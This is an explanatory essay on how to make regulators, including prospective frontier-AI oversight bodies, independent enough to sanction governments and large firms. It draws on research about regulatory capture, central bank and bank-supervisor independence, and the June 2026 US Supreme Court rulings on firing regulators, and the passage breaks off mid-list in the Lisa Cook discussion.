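# How to design AI oversight bodies that can sanction governments and large firms

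## What independence means for a regulator, and the ways it is lost

An oversight body is a regulator, prosecutor, inspector or auditor whose job is to check others and to report or punish breaches. Examples include bank supervisors, aviation safety agencies, anti-corruption prosecutors, the accountants who audit listed companies, and the public offices that some governments have recently created to watch frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these bodies oversee organizations more powerful than they are. A government can dismiss the body's head or cut its budget. A large firm can fight every decision in court, lobby the legislature that funds the body, and hire away its most knowledgeable staff.

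If a firm expects a minister to call the regulator off, it won't believe the regulator's threats and can ignore the fine in the statute book. Political scientists treat this as a problem of credible commitment. People believe a promise or a threat when breaking it later would be difficult or damaging for whoever made it. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, give the example of a government that opens a state monopoly to competition. Private investors will stay away unless they trust ministers not to bend the rules later for political ends. Handing the decisions to people whom the minister cannot easily fire reassures investors more than a minister's promise, which the same minister can take back. Economists apply the same reasoning to central banks and inflation. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, adds a more self-interested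 motive: a government that fears losing office can use an independent agency to keep its policy out of a successor's reach.

Gilardi and Maggetti report that in Western Europe, energy and telecoms regulators have considerably more of this protection in law than food safety or environmental agencies. This fits the credibility explanation, because governments had investors to reassure in energy and telecoms. An AI safety regulator looks more like a food safety agency, which is a reason to doubt that legislators will protect it unless pressed.

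### Four rules

Formal independence is a regulator's legal protection from interference. It depends mostly on the rules for who appoints the head, how long the head serves, who can remove the head, and who funds the regulator. American financial regulators show many ways these rules can vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) compares eight of them, but it predates the Supreme Court's June 2026 rulings on firing regulators.

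| Rule | Variant that exposes the head | Variant that protects the head |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president or a minister chooses alone | The president nominates and the Senate must confirm, as at all eight US agencies |
| Term | A few years, renewable | Fourteen years, not renewable, as for governors of the Federal Reserve |
| Funding | The legislature votes the budget, as for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The body sets its own budget and covers it from fees, as at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency |
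| Removal | At will: at any time and for any reason | For cause: only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance |

Many regulators are funded and appointed in ways that expose them to political pressure. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries in 2016 and found that 88% had annual budgets. The executive appointed most of the heads, parliament appointed 15%, and only eight of the regulators used a search committee to find a new chair. Heads are better protected against removal. RSCAS (2009), a survey of 175 agencies in 88 countries, found that the typical head served a fixed five-year term and could be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to the agency's decisions. But the term was renewable, which gives a head who wants a second term a reason to please whoever grants it.

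Two of the rules in the table are less clear-cut than they look. Funding a regulator through fees frees it from the legislature, but the money then comes from the firms it regulates, so protection against one kind of pressure may expose it to another. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoids both by drawing its money from the Federal Reserve. Nobody has a convincing ranking of appointment methods. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) drops the method of appointment from its scale of formal independence, because it either did not vary with the other protections or did not fall into a sensible order.

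### Information, powers and staff

A head whom nobody can fire is still useless without three other things.

A regulator can lose its independence when those it oversees control its access to information. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes how this worked inside OpenAI at the time. The company's board could veto management's decisions about a dangerous model, but it relied on a preparedness team and a safety advisory group to learn about the danger. The chief executive, whom the board could overrule, controlled who sat on both.

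The legal power to punish matters as much. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the model for later American independent agencies, in 1887 to regulate the railroads. By 1892 the courts had cut back its functions so far that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave it alone. In a letter reprinted in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), Olney wrote that the commission was useful to the railroads because it satisfied the public's demand for regulation while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Congress did not give the commission real powers until 1906.

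A regulator can also lose independence through its staffing. In its first two years the same commission needed the Secretary of the Interior's approval for hires and salaries, a requirement that can keep a regulator weak without drawing much attention. The modern version of the problem is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. Over half the regulators in the OECD's survey placed no restriction on where their professional staff had worked before or could work afterwards.

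### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that breaking a rule earns a firm 500 million and that the fine is 1 billion. The firm pays only if the body detects the violation, the head is willing to act, and the fine survives in court. Put detection at 0.8 and survival in court at 0.9. Put willingness at 0.5 for a head removable at will and at 0.9 for a protected one. The expected fine is then:

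- head removable at will: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 billion = 360 million
- protected head: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 billion = 648 million

A firm that cares only about money breaks the rule in the first case, where it expects to gain 140 million by doing so, and obeys in the second, where it would expect to lose 148 million by breaking it. With these numbers, the firm switches at a willingness of about 0.69.

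Parliament could instead try to fix the first case by raising the fine. About 1.4 billion would be enough if the exposed head stayed just as willing to impose the larger sum, which seems doubtful. Protecting the head may not be enough either. If the firm hides its conduct better and the probability of detection falls to 0.6, the protected head's expected fine drops to 486 million and the violation becomes profitable again.

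All these figures are made up, and the argument depends on the two for willingness. The cases in the following sections test whether legal protection really raises the willingness of a regulator's head from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

### On paper and in practice

Actual independence is how far a body makes its decisions without interference in practice. Legal independence is an imperfect predictor of it.

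Hanretty and Koop collected the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They could not observe interference directly, so they measured how often heads left within six months of a change of government and how fast heads turned over in general. Regulators with more legal protection scored higher on actual independence, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection came with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in actual independence. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, came with about twice as large an increase. The effect of legal protection appears only after the model accounts for differences such as the rule of law and the number of parties whose consent a government needs. Without those adjustments, legal and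 actual independence hardly correlate (0.03).

Turnover is a crude measure of independence, since a head may last for decades by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop looked for such people among the longest-serving heads and did not find them, which eases this concern a little. Gilardi and Maggetti report a closer study that found no statistically reliable link between formal and actual independence, though it covered only 16 regulators. They conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Based on that evidence, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so.

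BaFin also shows that interference is hard to detect. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, investigators asked whether the finance ministry, which supervised BaFin, had pressured it. According to *Independence Day for financial regulators in Europe?* (Langenbucher, 2021), neither the European markets authority nor a parliamentary inquiry found concrete evidence that it had. The European authority was still concerned, because BaFin had reported to the ministry so often and in such detail that the ministry could have intervened whenever it disagreed. Langenbucher therefore counts day-to-day supervision and reporting duties as elements of independence alongside the four rules.

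Hanretty and Koop's most useful finding for a designer may be that regulators' heads most often lost their jobs because the government declined to reappoint them. Clear-cut dismissals were rare. More heads resigned under political pressure, as the director of Norway's financial regulator did in 1992 after a dispute with the finance ministry. Britain's Labour government chose not to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading. Some observers said he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries, others that he was not up to the job. Portugal's government did the same to Abel Mateus, the chairman of its competition authority, after rows with ministers over his aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. A rule that heads can be removed only for cause does not protect someone whose term has run out. A single long, non-renewable term would have taken away the government's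 power to withhold reappointment.

### Capture, and what counts as proof of it

Capture means that a body comes to serve those it should check. The captor may be the government of the day, working through appointments and budgets, or a firm or industry, working through jobs, lobbying and control of information. Gilardi and Maggetti measure the two separately and suggest that an agency that depends on politicians is likely to be more independent of industry, because it cannot serve both. The Portuguese case fits that view poorly, because the ministers and the utilities seem to have wanted the same thing. A government that is courting AI companies could easily also want what those companies want.

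*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of how firms capture regulators. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains the regulation it wants, and the result is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries most want the state to protect them from new rivals, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. They succeed because the gains go to a small group while the losses are spread across many people. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about 5 billion dollars a year, but no single voter lost enough to make the subject worth studying, while the refiners had a strong incentive to study it. A politician who refused ten large industries would face a well-funded effort from each to elect someone more cooperative.

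Stigler found evidence of the railroads' influence in state limits on truck weights. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, weight limits were tighter where rail hauls were short and trucks were the greater threat. His statistics on occupational licensing were much weaker, as he admitted. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists the famous sentence first among the article's faults, as an overclaim. But the article ends with good advice for anyone designing a regulator. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railroads. To get a different commission, he argued, people had to change its political support and reward commissioners on some basis other than their services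 to the industry.

Carpenter and Moss object to how easily Stigler's followers find capture. Stigler proposed to work out the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. Almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search on those terms will nearly always succeed. They ask for three things before anyone calls a case capture:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
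- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Olney's letter proves little by this standard, because it records what one interested lawyer hoped the railroad commission would become. A telecoms commissioner who votes for industry-friendly decisions and takes a job with a regulated company about a year later makes capture plausible, but Carpenter and Moss insist that this is far from proof. They concede that their standard will miss some real cases. Scholars who accept it must still decide how much bias counts as capture, and The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that there is no accepted unit for measuring bias.

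They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new agency, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it. They expect weak capture to be fairly common, and it calls for repairing the regulator rather than abolishing it. Their standard of proof suits historians and people alleging capture, but someone drafting a statute can restrict the revolving door without first proving that anyone has abused it.

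### The worry about a body that answers to nobody

Every protection described so far also shields an agency head who is lazy, wrong or partisan. The Congressional Research Service says that insulating an agency from elected officials can make it less accountable to them, and that the regulated firms may gain influence over it instead. The concern is stronger in German constitutional law. Langenbucher explains that the law treats regulators as an extension of government and that the Constitutional Court accepts independent ones only in a few cases.

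Independence does not guarantee good work either. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent in law and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and important powers. Gilardi and Maggetti point out that it still took public blame for a "light-touch" approach and for failing to prevent the financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

The usual reply is that a regulator can be held to account for its decisions afterwards without taking orders beforehand. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* (2025) finds that more independent regulators tend to have more accountability measures, though the number of measures doesn't show whether any of them work. In the United States, such measures include testimony to Congress, outside audits and review by judges. A court can overturn an SEC decision as "arbitrary and capricious", but only after the SEC has made it.

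## Central banks and bank supervisors

Economists have better data on independence for central banks than for almost any other public body. Central bank governors regularly have to act against the wishes of the governments that appointed them, although setting interest rates is not strictly oversight. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, which is much closer to what an AI regulator does.

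### Why a government would give up control of interest rates

The usual argument comes from a model that the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983. Governments want more output and employment than the economy can sustain, especially before an election. Inflation can provide a boost, but only if it turns out higher than people expected when they agreed their wages and prices. In a simple version of the model, the government tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

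L = π² + λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation and y is output relative to its sustainable level. The government wants output to be k above that level, and λ is how much it cares about output compared with inflation. Output rises one for one with surprise inflation, so y = π − e, where e is the inflation people expect.

Take invented values of k = 4 and λ = 1, with everything in percentage points.

- The government promises zero inflation and people believe it. Keeping the promise gives a loss of 16. Breaking it with 2% inflation raises output by 2 and cuts the loss to 8, so the government breaks it.
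- People now expect 2%, and the government's best choice becomes 3%. Once they expect 3%, it chooses 3.5%.
- The process stops at 4%, where a further surprise would cost more than it gained. Output is back at its sustainable level and the loss is 32.

Economists call those 4 points of pointless inflation (λ × k) the inflation bias. The government's loss is twice what it would have been if it had been unable to break its promise.

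Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to give the decision to a "conservative" central banker who cares less about output than the public does. If the banker's λ is 0.25, inflation settles at 1%, and the public's loss, still measured with its own λ of 1, falls from 32 to 17. A banker who cared only about prices would bring inflation to zero but do nothing to support output after an unexpected negative shock. In the model, a government with a λ of 1 offsets half of such a shock, and the conservative banker offsets a fifth. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who was more conservative than the public but still gave some weight to output.

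For a central bank to be independent, the government has to appoint a governor who is willing to disagree with it and then not interfere. A statute can help prevent interference, but it is much harder to write a law that makes a president want to appoint such a governor.

### Turning a statute into a number

The index that most economists use to compare central bank laws comes from Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They read the laws of up to 72 countries for the years 1950 to 1989 and scored 16 features from 0 (least independent) to 1. Three of the features cover the governor's term, appointment and dismissal:

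| Rule | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Under four years: 0 | Five years: 0.5 | Over eight years: 1 |
| Appointment | By one or two members of the executive: 0 | By the legislature: 0.5 | By the bank's own board: 1 |
| Dismissal | By the executive, unconditionally: 0 | At the legislature's discretion: 0.5 | Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.83 |

A fourth feature is whether the governor may hold another government office. The average of the four features makes up a fifth of the index.

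Suppose a law gives the governor a five-year term (0.5), has the cabinet appoint them (0.25), allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and bars them from other government jobs (1). These four scores average about 0.65. If parliament then lets the president fire the governor at will, the average drops to about 0.44, but the total index falls by only 0.04. Half of the total depends on how strictly the law limits the bank's lending to the government. A country can therefore remove all of its governor's protection against dismissal with little change in its ranking.

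Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024), in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, criticise the index for this kind of arithmetic. They argue that neither a meaningful term nor protection from removal at will helps much without the other, so their own index scores the two together. They also replaced the 1992 weights with weights from a survey of 87 respondents, mostly central bank governors and general counsels. Central bankers know which rules matter in practice, but they are not neutral judges of how much protection they need.

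Because governments can ignore laws, Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often central bank governors changed. Frequent changes suggest that ministers are pushing governors out. This measure misses governors who stay in office because they do what ministers want. Governors may also lose their jobs because inflation is high, so turnover can be a result of inflation rather than its cause.

### Friendlier governors

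If protective laws worked as intended, governments that passed them should have started appointing more independent people. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, tested this on 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They judged each appointment in three ways:

- whether the new governor had come straight from a job in the executive, shared the ruling party's ideology or had relatives in it
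- whether the international press described the choice as political
- whether economists who knew the country considered the person independent at the time (262 of the 587 they contacted replied)

About 27% of the governors came straight from the executive, and 45% shared the ruling party's ideology. Shared ideology is weak evidence of obedience, since a government that hates inflation may well pick an ally who hates it too. But the main result holds for each of the three tests separately.

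Ioannidou and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and found almost no link between a central bank's score for legal protection and the independence of its new governor. They also found almost no link when they looked only at the rules on appointment, term and dismissal, which exist to prevent political interference.

Once a central bank gained the power to set monetary policy, stronger protection for its governor began to go with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues argue that a government that can no longer give the bank orders, or easily fire its governor, has more reason to appoint someone it trusts. They can't attribute the change to control of monetary policy alone, because countries tended to pass several reforms together. The pattern was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF),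 which were under outside scrutiny.

This is a serious problem for the idea that protecting regulators makes them more willing to act. The earlier example with invented numbers assumed that a protected head would be willing to punish a powerful firm 90% of the time. But a government that can no longer frighten the head can instead appoint someone who was never willing to punish powerful firms, and a long fixed term then protects that person for longer.

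### What political appointments do to inflation

Governors who looked more independent when they were appointed had better results. Ioannidou and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in their measure of independence was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point lower chance of a government debt crisis during the governor's time in office. They warn that this does not show that political appointees cause inflation, because governments may make more political appointments when inflation is already high and money is short.

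In the IMF working paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) tried harder to separate cause from effect. They examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024. They classed a change as political if the government had pushed out the old governor over policy or picked the new one for political reasons, and all three read the press coverage of the unclear cases. They counted 50 political changes, only five of them in advanced economies. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

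They then compared countries after a political change of governor with countries where no governor had changed, allowing for earlier trends in inflation, growth and interest rates. Short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and growth picked up, though the estimates are imprecise. This is the temptation in the Barro-Gordon model, where the government gets an economic boost but also higher inflation.

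The damage to credibility is visible in inflation expectations, which are well anchored if people still expect the bank to hit its target after a month of bad inflation figures. An inflation surprise of one percentage point raised expected inflation over the next year by 0.36 points under governors whose appointments were not political, and by 0.79 points under political appointees. Forecasters also expected political appointees to raise interest rates less in response to inflation.

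Much of this came from appointees whom Bolhuis and colleagues call unorthodox, meaning governors who favour experimental tools or will help finance the government. In the two years after such an appointment, expected inflation five years ahead rose by about one percentage point relative to a matched comparison group. It did not rise after political appointments of orthodox governors. This difference may partly reflect the labelling, which used press articles from each governor's whole term, so a governor who let inflation get out of control was more likely to be called unorthodox.

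Long-term inflation expectations were about one percentage point above target in countries where most changes of central bank governor were political, and more than two points above where nearly all were. A country's score on a standard index of legal independence was unrelated to how often it had political changes of governor or to how far expectations exceeded the target.

### Why older studies found that the law works

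Many studies have found the opposite, that legal independence lowers inflation. Robin Bade and Michael Parkin reached that conclusion in an early and influential study of twelve industrial countries. Cukierman and colleagues found the same for industrial countries but not for developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation much better than legal independence did. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, and several differences in method explain much of it.

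Most of the positive findings come from comparing countries, because central bank laws rarely change. But a country that writes a strict central bank law and obeys it probably has other habits that keep inflation low, and in a comparison across countries the effects of those habits are attributed to the law. Bolhuis and colleagues follow the same country before and after a change of governor, which removes the effect of habits that stay constant.

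The indices also measure different things from the newer studies. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the 1992 index, and a ban on such lending may restrain inflation whoever runs the bank. Ioannidou and colleagues examine whom governments appoint. The findings could both be true, because the law may prevent the finance ministry from funding itself with newly created money without making the governor any more independent.

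Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2008 that greater central bank independence lowered inflation only in countries with strong institutions, as Fraccaroli reports in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*. Hanretty and Koop's result on the rule of law is consistent with this. Legal protection seems to work best in countries where governments already tend to follow the law, which are the countries that need it least.

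### Turkey

Turkey's central bank counted as legally independent while President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, repeatedly replaced its governors. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya and promoted his deputy, Murat Uysal, who held the post for sixteen months.

The next governor, Naci Ağbal, had been Erdoğan's finance minister and came directly from another senior job in the executive, so any test based on political ties would have marked the appointment as political. Ağbal nevertheless raised the main interest rate from 10.25% to 19% in about four months. Erdoğan fired him in March 2021, two days after the last increase. The lira fell sharply when the markets reopened after the weekend.

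Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate to 14% by the end of 2021 while prices were rising fast. Official annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

This history fits the usual theories poorly in two ways. Ağbal's political ties did not predict what he would do, because the scores in the governor studies are averages and are a poor guide to any one person. Investors also reacted badly almost at once, but Erdoğan accepted the damage and continued the policy for two more years.

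Turkey also shows how much the data depend on judgement. Bolhuis and colleagues counted the 2024 resignation of a later governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, as non-political. She resigned after a newspaper reported that her father had interfered in the bank's work, which the bank denied. The deputy governor took over.

Open dismissals of this kind are rare in advanced economies, although President Trump's attempt to dismiss the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook shows they are possible. Officials can also be pressured to leave without a formal dismissal. Ioannidou and colleagues mention the case of Yannis Stournaras, the governor of Greece's central bank. Prosecutors charged his wife, and a court acquitted her many years later. Many observers saw the prosecution as a way to make him resign.

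### Supervisors who discipline banks

Bank supervision resembles AI regulation more closely than interest rate policy does. The supervisor inspects particular firms, tells them to stop profitable but risky activities, and sometimes closes them. The firms know more about their own risks than the supervisor does, and they have allies in government.

Politicians also have reasons to interfere with bank supervision, because voters like lending booms and dislike bank failures before an election. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, by Del Angel and Richardson, examines such interference in the United States during the Progressive Era, in the early twentieth century, when state governors gained control of some previously independent bank supervisors. After that, fewer of the banks these supervisors oversaw failed during governors' election campaigns. Nationally chartered banks, which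 the governors did not control, showed no such dip, and campaigns for other offices had no effect. Weak banks do not recover on an electoral schedule, so the supervisors most likely waited until after the vote to close them. Fewer businesses went bankrupt during the campaigns, which helps to explain why a governor would want the delay.

Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, built a dataset of reforms in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019 and combined it with the accounts of more than 3,000 banks. Their scoring resembles the central bank index but adds two questions about interference: whether the supervisor needs the government's approval to issue binding rules, and whether it needs approval for its budget. They give no credit for a head appointed by the executive, a quarter of a point for one chosen by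 parliament, and a full point only for one chosen by independent bodies without any politicians. A term of more than six years also earns full marks.

The study tracked reforms rather than independence scores because the scores can be misleading. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, had more freedom in practice than its low score suggests, while Turkey's bank supervisor scores high even though the IMF saw several ways the government could influence it.

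In the year after a reform that increased the supervisor's independence, the share of bank loans that borrowers were failing to repay was about 2.8 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Banks became slightly more efficient and no less profitable, but they lent less. In a published version, which covers 98 countries and uses the index itself, a one-unit rise in the index is associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in bad loans (Sowerbutts, *Regulatory independence and financial stability*). The figures are not directly comparable, since a reform can be large or small. The lower figure is probably safer to rely on, because countries often reform supervision after a crisis, when bad loans are likely to fall anyway as the economy recovers.

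Bad loans are also an imperfect measure, because supervisors influence which loans banks record as bad. A strict supervisor can make the figures look worse by forcing banks to report their losses. This would tend to understate the benefit of independence.

When the researchers replaced their index with one for central bank independence, the link with bad loans disappeared. An agency can be well protected in one of its jobs and exposed in another, so a law that makes a ministry's science institute independent would not automatically protect a new AI enforcement unit inside it. With the original index, the link was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor. Sowerbutts suggests that better information may be the reason, but the prestige of an established institution could also contribute.

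Bank supervisors that are independent of ministers can still be captured by the banks they oversee. Fraccaroli and colleagues point out that independence makes lobbying the government less useful to a bank, which can then turn to the supervisor directly with bribes or job offers.

### Two supervisors instead of one

One possible defence against capture is to divide supervision between two bodies. In a theory that goes back to the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, each supervisor has only part of the information and can offer a firm only part of what it wants. Capturing one is therefore worth less to the firm, and capturing both is harder.

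Fraccaroli studied who supervised banks in 116 countries from 1970 to 2016. In 2016, the central bank was the sole supervisor in 66% of them, a separate agency was in 21%, and the two shared supervision in 13%. Sharing by itself made little reliable difference to bad loans once he accounted for worldwide changes from year to year. But in countries with above-median corruption, the share of loans that were bad was about five percentage points lower under shared supervision. In less corrupt countries, there was no significant difference.

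Fraccaroli also checked whether capture could explain the result, since supervisors that were both captured by banks might have been letting them hide bad loans. Fraccaroli assumed that captured supervisors would let banks run down their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. Capital tended to be higher under shared supervision in corrupt countries, which counts against this explanation.

The evidence is still limited. Countries rarely change who supervises their banks, so there are few cases to learn from, and the study measures capture by a general rating of the country's corruption. Fraccaroli describes the result as a correlation, not proof of cause. He also notes that two supervisors may coordinate poorly and act too late. His figures give little reason to expect a second AI regulator to help in a country with fairly low corruption.

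A good rule for splitting oversight between two bodies is to give them different heads, because a firm would otherwise have only one person to win over. France had a supervisory authority with its own name, but the governor of the Banque de France chaired it, so Fraccaroli counted it as part of the central bank.

### Tucker's test for delegation

All this assumes that independence is desirable if it can be achieved. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is less sure. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he argues that independent agencies make important decisions that voters cannot reverse by voting, and that good results alone do not give them the right to do so. He would let a legislature delegate power to an insulated agency only under strict conditions, including these:

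- the legislature can state the goal clearly enough to judge whether the agency has met it
- the public's preferences about the goal are fairly stable
- politicians have a real problem keeping their own promises about it
- there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work
- the agency will not have to make major choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values

Interest rate policy aimed at low inflation does reasonably well on this test, but bank supervision does worse. Fraccaroli and colleagues cite Tucker's point that it is hard to set a supervisor a measurable target. They add that supervisors' decisions create more visible losers, such as a family that cannot get a mortgage because of a lending limit. They think this helps to explain why governments have been slower to give independence to supervisors than to central banks.

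Frontier AI regulation clearly meets the condition about promises, since a government that wants AI investment will be tempted to go easy on the companies. It does less well on most of the other conditions, because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model must be, the tests are immature, and blocking a model could move billions of dollars from one company to another. By Tucker's standard, the strongest case is for delegating narrow tasks, such as checking whether a developer ran the required safety tests and reported the results honestly. Elected politicians would still decide how much risk to accept.

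An AI regulator's lack of a measurable target also makes interference harder to see. Anyone can compare the monthly inflation figure with a central bank's target. Bond and currency traders also have money at stake and react to a bad appointment within days. This signal is usually small. Ioannidou and colleagues found that an appointment one standard deviation more independent raised government bond returns by 0.12% over eleven days. If an AI regulator quietly stopped enforcing its rules, there might be no visible sign until a serious accident, and the share prices of the companies it regulates could well rise.

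## The US rulings of June 2026 on firing regulators

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, at will. Members of most other major US regulators have probably also lost their protection against being fired without cause. In *Trump v. Cook*, released the same day, the Court voted five to four to let a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep her job while she fights her dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions.

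### From a postmaster to the FTC

The US Constitution has rules for appointing senior officials but, apart from impeachment, none for firing them. In 1789, the first Congress set up the first departments with laws that assumed the president could dismiss their heads. Roberts thinks that settled the matter. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent in *Slaughter*, replies that the 1789 debate was about whether the president had this power at all, and left open whether Congress could limit it.

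The first big test of the president's power to fire officials was *Myers v. United States* (1926). Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Myers sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that presidents must be able to remove people for whom they can no longer be responsible.

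Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court appeared to change its mind. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the salary. The justices unanimously upheld the limit on removal, reasoning that the FTC did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and so had no share in the executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

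The Court began to abandon that reasoning in the 1980s, even while it upheld protection for the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson*. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress could not bar the president from firing an agency's single head without cause. Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by giving the bureau several members, like the FTC, but six years later he ruled that this would not solve it.

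Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner in the 2026 case, was a Democrat whom Donald Trump had first nominated in 2018. In March 2025 he fired her and the other remaining Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse either of neglect or misconduct. The firings left two Republicans on the five-seat commission, where no party may hold more than three seats.

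### What counts as executive power

Under Roberts's broad test, an agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Supreme Court found that the FTC does this by writing rules with the force of law, deciding cases in-house, and suing companies in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

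A US regulator that could fine an AI developer or order it to hold back a model would almost certainly meet the same test. The president could then fire its head at will, even if the statute restricted removal.

Congress might still be able to protect the head of a body that investigates AI developers and reports to Congress from being fired without cause. Roberts accepts that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and he cites an earlier ruling that treated investigating and informing as such help. But this body could not impose penalties, and it is unclear how far it could go in forcing a company to hand over documents. Congress probably can no longer give the same protection to the head of a body that punishes.

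### The case for presidential control

Voters do not choose the members of a regulatory commission. If the law protects those members from being fired and they block a safe AI model or let a dangerous one through, the president can truthfully say that the law forbade firing them, and members of Congress can blame the experts. If the president can fire them at will, the president loses that excuse, and voters know whose fault the failure is and can vote accordingly. Alexander Hamilton argued similarly in the 1780s against having several people run the executive, because they could hide their mistakes behind one another.

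An agency protected from the president is still subject to political pressure, because Congress controls most agencies' budgets and can summon their heads to hearings. Roberts quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, who wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's power over it. Some of that power can go to a committee chair whom only one state or district can vote out.

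Humphrey's case supports the majority, because it shows that a rule allowing removal only for cause can protect a captured regulator as easily as an honest one. Justice Neil Gorsuch points out in a separate opinion that Humphrey owed the job mainly to party loyalty and had close connections to lumber interests in the Northwest that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. In office, Humphrey called the agency an instrument of oppression. Roosevelt had just won an election on a promise of very different economic policies, but the law required him to keep Humphrey for five more years.

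Slaughter's side also had trouble saying where protection from removal should stop. It asked judges to accept any limit that Congress had reasonable grounds to impose. Roberts replied that on this view Congress could shield the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department, and he could not see why Congress would have to leave the president any say in firings.

Sotomayor answers that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC. They name its chair, shape its budget and could always fire a commissioner for neglecting the job. The agency's priorities shifted a good deal between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. She adds that continuity and impartiality are also constitutional values, and that Congress is better placed than judges to weigh them against accountability.

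The majority's argument is most convincing for broad policy. Voters can form a view on whether AI rules should be strict or loose, but they are much less likely to notice that a president has told a regulator to spare a friendly company, and they will rarely choose a president on that basis. A second-term president also does not face voters again.

Gorsuch voted with the majority but sees a related danger. These agencies write rules and judge cases as well as enforcing the law, and presidents now have power over all three functions. A company out of favour with the president might survive an investigation by one agency, only for a second to ban one of its business practices and a third to bring it before an in-house judge. An AI developer in that position has a strong reason to please the president, and doing so may have little to do with making its models safer.

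### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the central bank, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loans. Less than half an hour after the accusation, Trump demanded her resignation on social media, and five days later he fired her. No president had ever tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history. Cook's 14-year term was due to end in 2038.

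The administration accepted that Congress may protect Federal Reserve governors. It argued instead that the protection was very weak. On its reading, judges could not review the president's decision that there was cause, almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would do, and no court could keep her in office while the case went on. The Supreme Court rejected all of this, because accepting any one of those arguments would have turned removal for cause into removal at will. It set these ground rules:

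- Before the dismissal, the governor must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline for doing so. An exchange in writing is enough. A post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" is not.
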